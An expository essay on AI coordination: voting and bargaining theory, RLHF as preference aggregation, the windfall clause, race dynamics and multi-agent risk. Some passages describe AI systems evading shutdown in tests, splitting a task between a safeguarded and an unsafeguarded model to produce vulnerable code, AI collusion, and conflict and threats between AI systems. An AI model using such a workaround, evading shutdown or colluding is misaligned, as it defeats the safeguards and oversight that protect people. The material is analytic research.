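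Other bodies give states different weights. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The International Monetary Fund bases votes largely on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone.

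A member's share of the votes can be a misleading measure of its power. Suppose an AI agency gives the United States 45 votes, China 45 and all other countries together 10. If a motion needs 51 votes, any two of the three can pass it, so the group with 10 votes has as much power as either the United States or China. If a motion needs 60 votes, the United States and China must both agree, and the other countries have no influence.

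Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, for a choice between two options, weighting votes in proportion to each voter's stake produces the greatest total utility. Everyone has a life at stake in decisions about extinction, which favours weighting votes by population. Stakes differ more for rules that affect only the price of AI services. However, states with frontier developers could ignore a majority that had no means of enforcing its decision, so a fair distribution of votes does not solve the commitment problem.

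Many of those affected by AI cannot vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that representatives could speak for small children and animals. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. A representative for future generations would still have to decide what future people want from AI policy. Supporters of a pause say future people want to exist, while supporters of faster development say future people want the cures and wealth that AI could bring.

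### Whose preferences a model learns

AI companies also combine people's preferences when they train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the company fits a "reward model" that gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The model predicts that the share of people who prefer *y* to another answer *z* is

1/(1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))).

The company then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This method treats disagreement as random error around one correct score, even when people want different things.

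*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that such training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, answers that win more often must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently.

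The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, but adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 70 per cent of people want a full answer to a medical question, would accept one with warnings, and like a refusal least. The other 30 per cent prefer warnings, then a refusal, then the full answer. When the company compares one answer of each kind, the full answer wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and the answer with warnings wins 65 per cent. If the company adds a reworded refusal, the full answer still wins 70 per cent, but the answer with warnings now wins 77 per cent, so the chatbot learns to add warnings even though nobody's preferences have changed.

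In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed to remedy this by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. They proved that this works, but someone has to choose how to measure resemblance. Companies may also change the voting rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many companies record only the majority's preference for each pair of answers before they fit the scores. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. The full answer in the example would then come first in both cases.

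Other recent proofs concern a more basic failure. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple reward model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. The model has to score all answers with the same few parameters, so fitting the other comparisons may make it get a unanimous one wrong. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended this result to more complex models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). These proofs don't establish how often the failure happens in commercial chatbots.

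Cycles are also a problem, because scores always put answers in a single order and so cannot represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues that, under a probabilistic model of preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. As with elections, the probability depends on how varied preferences are. A cycle among bad answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all.

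A method called Nash learning from human feedback drops the scores and trains a model to choose answers with probabilities that no other way of choosing could beat on average. If one answer beats all others, the model always gives it. In a cycle like the assembly's, it would give each answer a third of the time. In 2025, Paul Gölz and colleagues compared Nash learning with standard training by how far average satisfaction can fall below the best possible level. When people reliably pick the answer they like better, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning, which does about as well as any method can with such data.

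Evaluators can also vote strategically. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the company averages the ratings, the third evaluator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would be 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues propose that companies ask a jury to rank the same answers and combine the rankings using an openly chosen rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) described some of these links between social choice and training as still "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

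### Collective constitutions

A better voting rule doesn't determine who should vote. Companies have mostly recruited paid evaluators through online labour platforms. Some also train models on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and have tried asking the public what the constitution should contain.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model's constitution and vote on each other's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers favoured statements with support in both main opinion groups, and the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests.

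The experiment showed that a public process can produce a usable model. But a rule that selects for agreement across groups leaves out the principles they disagree on most, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty. The organisers also chose the participants, the voting rule and how to turn statements into training data. In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers. OpenAI changed some of its written rules as a result, but it decided which changes to adopt.

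Companies could avoid some conflicts by offering different models to different people. This works better for disagreements about tone or politics than for disagreements about whether models should help with dangerous tasks, because a model that helps one group with biological weapons puts everyone else at risk.

### Do the theorems rule out collective control?

The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Abhilash Mishra applied the theorem to AI in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) and argued that no voting procedure can align a model with everyone. He recommended building models for narrower groups of users.

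Arrow's theorem does rule out perfect voting rules. It shows that every rule will violate some condition for some combination of preferences, but not how often or how badly. The economist Amartya Sen and most later theorists have treated it as a reason to compare imperfect rules. Deciding without a vote doesn't escape the theorem's conditions either. If the public has no say in how a company trains its model, the company's managers decide, which is much closer to dictatorship than any of the rules above.

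A group can also choose whether to risk cycling or deadlock. In a cycle of three options, each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. An assembly that requires more than two thirds for any change therefore cannot cycle among three options, but its status quo becomes hard to change. If the status quo is a pause, the three blocs will keep the pause, and if it is free release, they will keep free release. There is a good case for making "don't" the default for an irreversible action, much as courts presume innocence. But where companies need no permission to release a model, the default is to allow release.

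A more serious objection is that voting presupposes a fixed electorate and a fixed list of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's question arises only once both are fixed, and argues that if there is no good method for one fixed case, there is presumably none for cases that change. AI policy can change both. A decision about AI may determine which people exist in the future, and developers can create new options faster than an assembly can vote on them. If AI agents could vote for their users, someone might win by running more copies of an agent. Conitzer and colleagues raise the related problem of people who vote through several accounts.

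Democracies handle new voters and new proposals by holding further votes, and the blocs could also bargain over a compromise that was not on the original list. If an AI licence expires after a year, people can decide again. But once a group has published a dangerous model's weights, a later vote cannot undo that decision, even if new voters have joined.

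## Bargaining and joint plans

Each party to a negotiation can walk away, whereas a bloc that loses a vote in an assembly normally has to accept the result. If the United States and China discuss a joint limit on AI, either can leave and continue building, so neither will accept a deal worse than its fallback, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. A party with a good fallback can demand a lot even if it represents few people.

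### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable agreement between two parties. The agreement leaves no possible gain unused. It treats parties in identical positions identically. It does not depend on the scale on which either party measures its utility. And it stays the same if options that the parties would have rejected anyway disappear. Only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the agreement that maximises

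(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ)(*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ),

where *u* is what each party gets from the agreement and *d* is its fallback.

Suppose A and B could run a joint AI project worth 10 and divide that amount as they like. If they raced instead, A would get 4 and B would get 2. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over racing. If A's share of the project is *x*, this product is (*x* − 4)(8 − *x*), which is greatest at *x* = 6. A therefore gets 6 and B gets 4. Each receives its racing payoff plus half of the 4 units that cooperation adds.

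Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, this rule does not require anyone to compare one party's utility with another's. But it favors the party that would do better without an agreement. If racing would give A 8 and B nothing, A would get 9 of the 10 units. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting what skilled negotiators will agree on than for judging whether their agreement is fair.

### Paying for a better fallback

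Each unit A adds to its fallback raises A's share of the project by half a unit, even if A never uses the fallback. Suppose that before the talks each party can spend 0.5 on data centres that would raise its payoff from racing by 1.5 but are useless to the joint project. After subtracting the cost, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 6, 4 | 5.25, 4.25 |
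| A builds | 6.25, 3.25 | 5.5, 3.5 |

Building is the dominant strategy for both, so both build. They then divide the project exactly as they would have without the data centres, and each has wasted 0.5. The prospect of talks about slowing down could therefore speed up construction for a while.

A party also gains by making the other's fallback worse. If A could make racing worth nothing to B, for instance by cutting off B's chip supply, A's share would rise to 7 and B's would fall to 3.

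Another tactic is to make a demand that one cannot take back. If A binds itself to refuse anything below 7, B has to choose between 3 from the project and 2 from racing. But if B has meanwhile bound itself to refuse anything below 5, they will race. Clifton warns that AI systems or the people in charge of them could rush to make such commitments, which is known as a "commitment race". Close monitoring can reveal that a rival is preparing to bind itself, but it can also make commitments more effective, because a commitment only puts pressure on a rival who can see it.

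### Why bargains fail

War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. In his example, two states can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives it an even chance of winning the full $100, so each expects to gain $30 on average. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. An AI race is similar, since it uses up resources and creates dangers that an agreement could avoid.

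Fearon's first explanation is private information that a party has reason to misstate. If both states are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Neither can simply trust the evidence the other shares, because each would get better terms by exaggerating its strength. Honest disclosure can also weaken a state's military position. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by revealing its war plan, because the plan would then have been less likely to work.

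This explanation fits AI well. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument, points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it. If A wrongly thinks racing would bring it 7 and B wrongly thinks it would get 5, together they will demand at least 12 from a project worth 10. A developer could prove its lead by showing a rival its training methods, but it would lose part of that lead. Outside evaluators could confirm what a model can do without revealing how the developer built it. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI tools could make such limited disclosure easier.

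But better information may not be enough. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that leaders may disagree about their relative strength mainly because it is too complex for them to judge. AI executives and ministers may have the same difficulty.

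The inability to commit can prevent a settlement even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins three times in four. An attacker then expects $55, and no split gives both states that much, so under any agreement at least one of them expects to gain by attacking. If the first attacker won only 60 per cent of the time, it would expect $40, and neither state would expect to gain by attacking under a split that gave each at least that much. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of workable agreements rather than eliminate it. The advantage could be larger with AI if a state could destroy its rival's project today but would be helpless once the project succeeded.

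Commitment is also difficult when the parties are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Superintelligence would be an extreme case. According to the LessWrong post, a country that builds it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others, who could then no longer hold it to its promises. Suppose A asks B to let it build superintelligence and promises to pay B 4 afterwards. B can get 2 by racing, so it should accept only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to pay.

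Of Fearon's explanations, the inability to commit is the most serious obstacle to an agreement on superintelligence. Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. The leader in AI could likewise give the other side a copy of each new model, but this would give more people access to dangerous systems. The LessWrong post suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its owner overpower other countries. Those countries would need to verify that it would refuse, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

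Fearon was less convinced that wars happen because the stakes are indivisible. States can pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Clifton describes a lottery based on a simulated war. Suppose two states, A and B, want a territory worth 100, war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and a simulator they both trust gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning. On average, war is worth 50 to A and 10 to B, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 70 and 30. But whichever state loses the draw can still expect to gain by fighting, so the lottery works only if both can commit to accept the result.

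Although only one developer can be the first to build superintelligence, developers could divide the income it brings, access to it and influence over its goals. The stakes would be indivisible only if each side found it intolerable for the other to have any influence at all.

### Joint plans when beliefs differ

If two governments build one AI system together, they have to decide whose wishes it follows when they disagree. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the system would give each government's preferences a fixed weight, but the theorem assumes that the governments agree on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that when they disagree on the probabilities, fixed weights can miss plans that both governments would prefer.

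In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that gave their wishes fixed weights could not offer both of them such a high expected value.

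Critch proved that a joint plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for both by their own estimates, only if it works like a series of such bets. The system must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the weights as it learns, so that

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what happened.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and something happens that A had given a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. If a second such event follows, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the second event had instead been one that A gave a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, both weights would have returned to 0.5.

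Both parties accept this beforehand because each expects to win. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its weight will rise to 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.2, so its expected weight after one event is 0.68. B, using its own probabilities, also expects 0.68.

The parties cannot both be right, and the one that loses a bet may want to renegotiate. If they divide the project's 10 units in proportion to their weights, B gets about 0.6 after losing two bets, but it could get 2 by racing. B may also think that it was unlucky rather than wrong. Critch's theorem does not account for fallbacks, so it does not guarantee that either party will want to stay in the project. They could agree that neither's share will fall below its fallback, but this would limit how much they can bet.

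Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moved across a grid for two owners who wanted it to reach different goals. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that a fifth would fail. The agent started towards the second owner's goal. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight in a row raised it about sixfold. The agent then turned towards the first owner's goal, and the second owner's expected reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an owner in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. When they ran the agent in a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell permanently to zero.

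Governments that disagree about the danger of AI could make a similar bet. They might agree that if their joint project's models start to evade shutdown in tests, the project will follow the more cautious government's wishes, and otherwise it will follow the more optimistic government's. They would have to bet on early signs like this one because no one would survive an extinction to carry out the agreement.

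The method assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they would have nothing to bet on. Yet months of debate among real experts barely narrowed their disagreement about extinction. Still, if B has evidence that A has not seen, A should try to learn from B before betting. Critch suggests that A might give up some control over the system in exchange for the information. He also warns that parties may lie about their beliefs and exaggerate their fallbacks.

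Another objection is that good forecasters do not necessarily have good values. Under this rule, a government that correctly predicts how fast AI will improve gains influence over what the AI is for. That may suit the two governments that accepted the bet, but it gives everyone else no reason to accept the result.

### The windfall clause

Developers can also share the benefits of AI without sharing control of it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when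 world output is $268 trillion, would donate about $488 billion.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | 0 |
| From $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 1% | $24 billion |
| From $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | | $488 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit. In 2019 such success seemed unlikely, so the promise was cheap. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of success, O'Keefe and colleagues put its expected present cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They discount at roughly 10 per cent a year; a rate of exactly 10 per cent gives about $1 billion. They argue that American courts would probably allow the promise, because courts judge a company's decision by what it could expect at the time. But a company with a 20 per cent chance of success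 would face twenty times the expected cost, so companies become less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

Companies may also try to escape their promises. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about 25% in the company. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could evade such promises through loopholes and accounting, and concede that careful drafting would not stop a company determined to break its word.

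Critics ask why governments should not simply tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way and says one aim of sharing AI profits is to avoid widening the gap between leading and lagging countries. It also argues that people whose work went into the training data have some claim to a share.

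The clause would do little to slow a race. In the earlier one-shot example, giving a tenth of the prize to the loser raised the leader's safety from 40 to 60 per cent. If the tenth goes to the public instead, the leader can raise its safety only to 45 per cent, because losing is still as bad as before. A promise of money will also not reassure a government that fears domination by its rival.

### Joint projects and access in return for restraint

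A joint project could end the race between its members. Twelve European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954 and have shared its costs and results ever since, but particle physics offers little military advantage. Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up around 1970 to enrich uranium, is a closer parallel. It shows that allies can share a sensitive technology, but also that sharing creates more places for it to leak. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its bomb programme.

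Rivals must also agree on who goes first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A joint AI project would raise the same difficulty over where to put the computers, because the host country could seize them. The members could divide the access keys so that the system runs only with everyone's consent, but each member could stop the project whenever it wanted better terms. A successful project would also concentrate enormous power in a few governments.

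A leader in AI could offer a rival access to chips or models if the rival stops trying to catch up. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can get help with civilian nuclear technology. Such help can have military uses. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips carry the same risk, because a country can use them to train a competing model.

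Giving a rival access to a model that runs on the leader's own computers is safer for the leader, who can end the access if the rival breaks the agreement. In the example, if A gave B benefits worth 4 all at once, B could keep them and still race for another 2. Yearly instalments would avoid this, but B would then depend on A, which might cut off access in an unrelated dispute. Paying for restraint also gives other countries a reason to start AI programmes so that they can demand payment for stopping.

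### Parties without a seat

An agreement that benefits everyone in a negotiation can harm people outside it. Suppose A and B can choose between a fast project worth a total of 10 to them and a slow one worth 9, and the fast one creates risks that make the rest of the world worse off by 30. The Nash solution maximises the product of A's and B's gains, which doesn't include anyone else's losses. It gives them 6 and 4 from the fast project but only 5.5 and 3.5 from the slow one, so they will choose the fast one.

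Outsiders can change this only if they have something to withhold. The Netherlands has some influence because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have no such leverage, and future generations can't have any. A windfall clause might send outsiders money, but the companies and their appointees would decide how to spend it, and money doesn't compensate anyone for a catastrophe. Better negotiation tools could also leave outsiders worse off. 80,000 Hours warns that groups with AI bargaining tools could gain an unfair advantage over those without them, and recommends making such tools widely available.

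## Which coordination problems matter most for advanced AI

Governments, companies and donors cannot work on every coordination problem at once. To rank the problems, they need to ask how bad failure would be, how likely it is without further effort, how far that effort could reduce the likelihood, and how soon somebody has to act.

Suppose a failure would cause a loss *L*, and effort would lower its probability from *p* to *p*′. The expected benefit of the effort is

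*L*(*p* − *p*′).

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi proposes measuring how tractable a risk is by the difference *p* − *p*′. Suppose a diplomatic campaign could cut the chance of a war over AI from 20 to 19 per cent, and the same money spent on computer security could cut the chance of an equally bad accident from 5 to 2 per cent. Spending the money on security would do three times as much good, although war is four times as likely. Timing can also change which problem should come first, since a limit on training is useless once somebody has completed the dangerous training run.

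### Weakest links, best efforts and mutual restraint

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that a group's protection may depend on the total of its members' efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. If four AI developers put in 2, 5, 6 and 9 units of effort, their protection would depend on 22 units in the first case, 2 in the second and 9 in the third.

| Type of collective good | Group's protection | Gain if the least careful developer adds 1 | Gain if the most careful developer adds 1 |
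|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort (the total counts) | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link (the smallest counts) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Single best effort (the largest counts) | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this distinction to states. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives the examples of diverting an asteroid, which one capable country could do for everyone, and eradicating polio, which requires every country to take part. Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and common standards, where they only need to make matching choices.

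Containing dangerous AI systems is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing control of such a system in a given year, and a tenth has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 17.8 per cent. Halving the tenth developer's risk lowers this to 13.2 per cent, but halving the risk at one of the other nine lowers it only to 17.4 per cent. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one developer's failure to isolate its agents harmed a company that had no part in the test.

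A weak model can also undermine the safeguards on a strong one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Erik Jones and co-authors tried to produce vulnerable code using a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one whose safeguards had been disabled. Each model alone produced the code less than 3 per cent of the time. Splitting the work between them succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

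The remedy is to raise the lowest standard through minimum security rules, inspections and help for developers who cannot protect their systems. Developers also need assurance that others will make the effort. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests language models with a game in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice. All do best if everyone chooses 10, but a player who expects somebody to choose 3 would waste any effort above 3. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) confirms that the best reply is to match the lowest effort. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to help a careless one, much as Barrett thinks stable countries have a reason to help failed states.

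Finding a method of aligning AI, or making it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, may require only one team to succeed. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and most developers now train their chatbots with some version of it. Goods that need only one provider still tend to be undersupplied, as Anomaly notes, because everyone would rather let somebody else pay. The remedy is to fund several strong teams and have them publish their findings. Getting developers to adopt a method is a separate problem. Human feedback spread quickly because it also made chatbots more useful, but a method that made models slower or less capable would put developers who used it at a disadvantage. Getting every developer to use such a method would again be a weakest-link problem, and would probably take a legal requirement.

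Pacing AI development requires mutual restraint. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, its rivals could still continue theirs. The remedy is an enforceable limit that also gives outsiders a reason to join. Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol and its trade restrictions with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries. More than 150 other countries could benefit without doing anything, and the wealthy countries had no assurance that their cuts would be enough.

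Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if a careful country can impose a trade penalty of 2 on a country that races alone, racing alone yields 3 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 from mutual care. But if both race, neither imposes the penalty, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Anomaly adds that the Montreal Protocol was easier to achieve because industry had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. A company that slows its most profitable research has no such substitute, so a well-designed AI treaty could still fail where the Montreal Protocol succeeded.

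Technical standards only require parties to make matching choices. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists the shared system of international time among Barrett's examples. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months without any law or penalty. Somebody has to propose a standard and bring the parties together, but then each party has its own reason to follow it. According to Ruhr University Bochum's summary (2021) of Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, states find this kind of coordination fairly easy but struggle to cooperate voluntarily. Standards therefore deserve less of the scarce political effort than pacing or containment.

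### Companies or countries first

The case for starting with competition between companies rests mostly on timing and tractability. Frontier developers decide on new training runs every few months, and most are subject to American law. Congress could also pass a law faster than diplomats could negotiate and verify a treaty.

People who consider rivalry between the United States and China the most important problem reply that such a law could provide only as much time as the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most. If safety research needs five years, the remaining time would have to come from an agreement between the two governments. A race between states also creates a risk of war.

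The choice therefore depends largely on how far behind safety research is, which nobody can measure well. A treaty also looks much harder to achieve at the moment, since the two governments have agreed to little more than talks. But engineers will need years to build and test tools to verify one, so they have to start well before politicians are ready to sign. The two efforts need different people, and a government can seek pacing rules at home while funding work on verification.

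### Many AI systems acting for many people

Other researchers worry more about what happens after people have handed over important decisions to AI systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguish between "single/single" delegation, in which one person or well-organised institution delegates to one AI system, and "multi/multi" delegation, in which many people delegate to many systems. Most safety research had dealt with the single/single case, which Critch and Krueger expect to be short-lived. Once one person can successfully delegate to a powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its creators will want to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it.

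People might manage the resulting mixture of systems with ordinary institutions. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol and the internet's technical rules as grounds for optimism. States agreed the protocol only 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, and engineers maintain the internet's rules without a formal hierarchy. As grounds for pessimism, Critch and Krueger cite the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind new weapons, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' automated trading systems contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. Prices recovered within the hour, partly because an exchange's safety mechanism paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. A failure that spread as fast through power grids or weapons might not be reversible.

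Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right, but argue that researchers should prepare technical solutions before the world needs them. They also decline to rank the research areas they describe. Critch ranked them in a later post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, roughly from least to most important and neglected in his view. The order tends to move from systems that serve one person to systems that serve many. A section of his interview with the Future of Life Institute is titled "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities". Externalities here are harms to people outside a transaction, which companies have too little commercial reason to prevent.

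Hammond and colleagues make a similar argument under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". In the example that opened the discussion of coordination problems, suppose each board asks an AI adviser that is perfectly aligned with that board whether to ship its model. Both advisers recommend shipping, because that is the dominant strategy, so each company loses 2 instead of 1, just as it did without the advisers.

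Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to reach an outcome they would all prefer. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete. To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of moving left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

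This was a small experiment with an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable systems can pursue selfish aims more effectively. These two problems therefore deserve more long-term research than miscoordination.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives particular weight to conflict because its main concern is "s-risks", risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Powerful AI systems that threaten each other could cause such suffering by carrying out their threats. People who think this could be worse than extinction will rank conflict higher than Critch and Krueger's focus on survival would suggest. *Priority areas* also points out that preventing conflict depends on the design of all the systems involved. One developer cannot solve the problem by building a peaceful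 system if its rival builds one that makes threats.

There is still little evidence about how likely this kind of catastrophe is, and it would require AI systems to control much more than they do today. It is therefore less urgent than pacing. But research on it costs little compared with delaying training, and developers will find it easier to change how their systems negotiate before governments and armies depend on those systems.

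### A future that nobody chooses

Even without a sudden disaster, competition could also take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the example of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers became more numerous and usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but groups that refused to farm tended to lose their land.

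AI could lead to something similar if digital minds came to make most decisions and could copy themselves. Those best at their jobs would multiply fastest, and their goals could gradually drift away from anything people had wanted. Assadi thinks only three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a community could ignore its competitors. This gives a lower limit on the probability:

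P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the previous safeguards have failed, and all of them assume that humanity survives. If the three probabilities are 80, 60 and 50 per cent, the limit is 24 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, one would have to believe that each safeguard is almost 80 per cent likely to appear when the others have not. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, and claims only that it takes a lot of confidence to dismiss the possibility.

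Countries often keep rules that put them at a disadvantage, which suggests that competition does not fully determine what they do. For instance, many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi answers that today's societies may have this freedom only because they are far richer than subsistence, and that technology changes too fast for competition to weed out disadvantageous practices, but either condition could end.

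It is also unclear how bad an evolutionary future would be, since evolution and competition have produced much that people value. And as Assadi points out, if competition rather than deliberate decisions shapes history, deciding to stop it may achieve little. The problem therefore ranks well below pacing and containment, even though its effects could last longest. An agreement that slowed the AI race would also weaken some of these competitive pressures, so for now it may do more good than a separate programme.

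### Objections to giving coordination priority

Some AI researchers think the main obstacle is technical. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a pause only postpones the disaster, and if somebody finds a cheap and reliable method, a pause may be unnecessary. But the technical work may need time more than anything else. If researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a good enough method, a two-year delay gives them a 19 per cent chance of finding one before anyone builds the dangerous system. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the delay gives them about 2 per cent. These researchers are therefore right that a pause without productive research achieves little. Their case is weaker if they think a method would be enough by itself, because every developer would have to use it, and aligned systems can still come into conflict.

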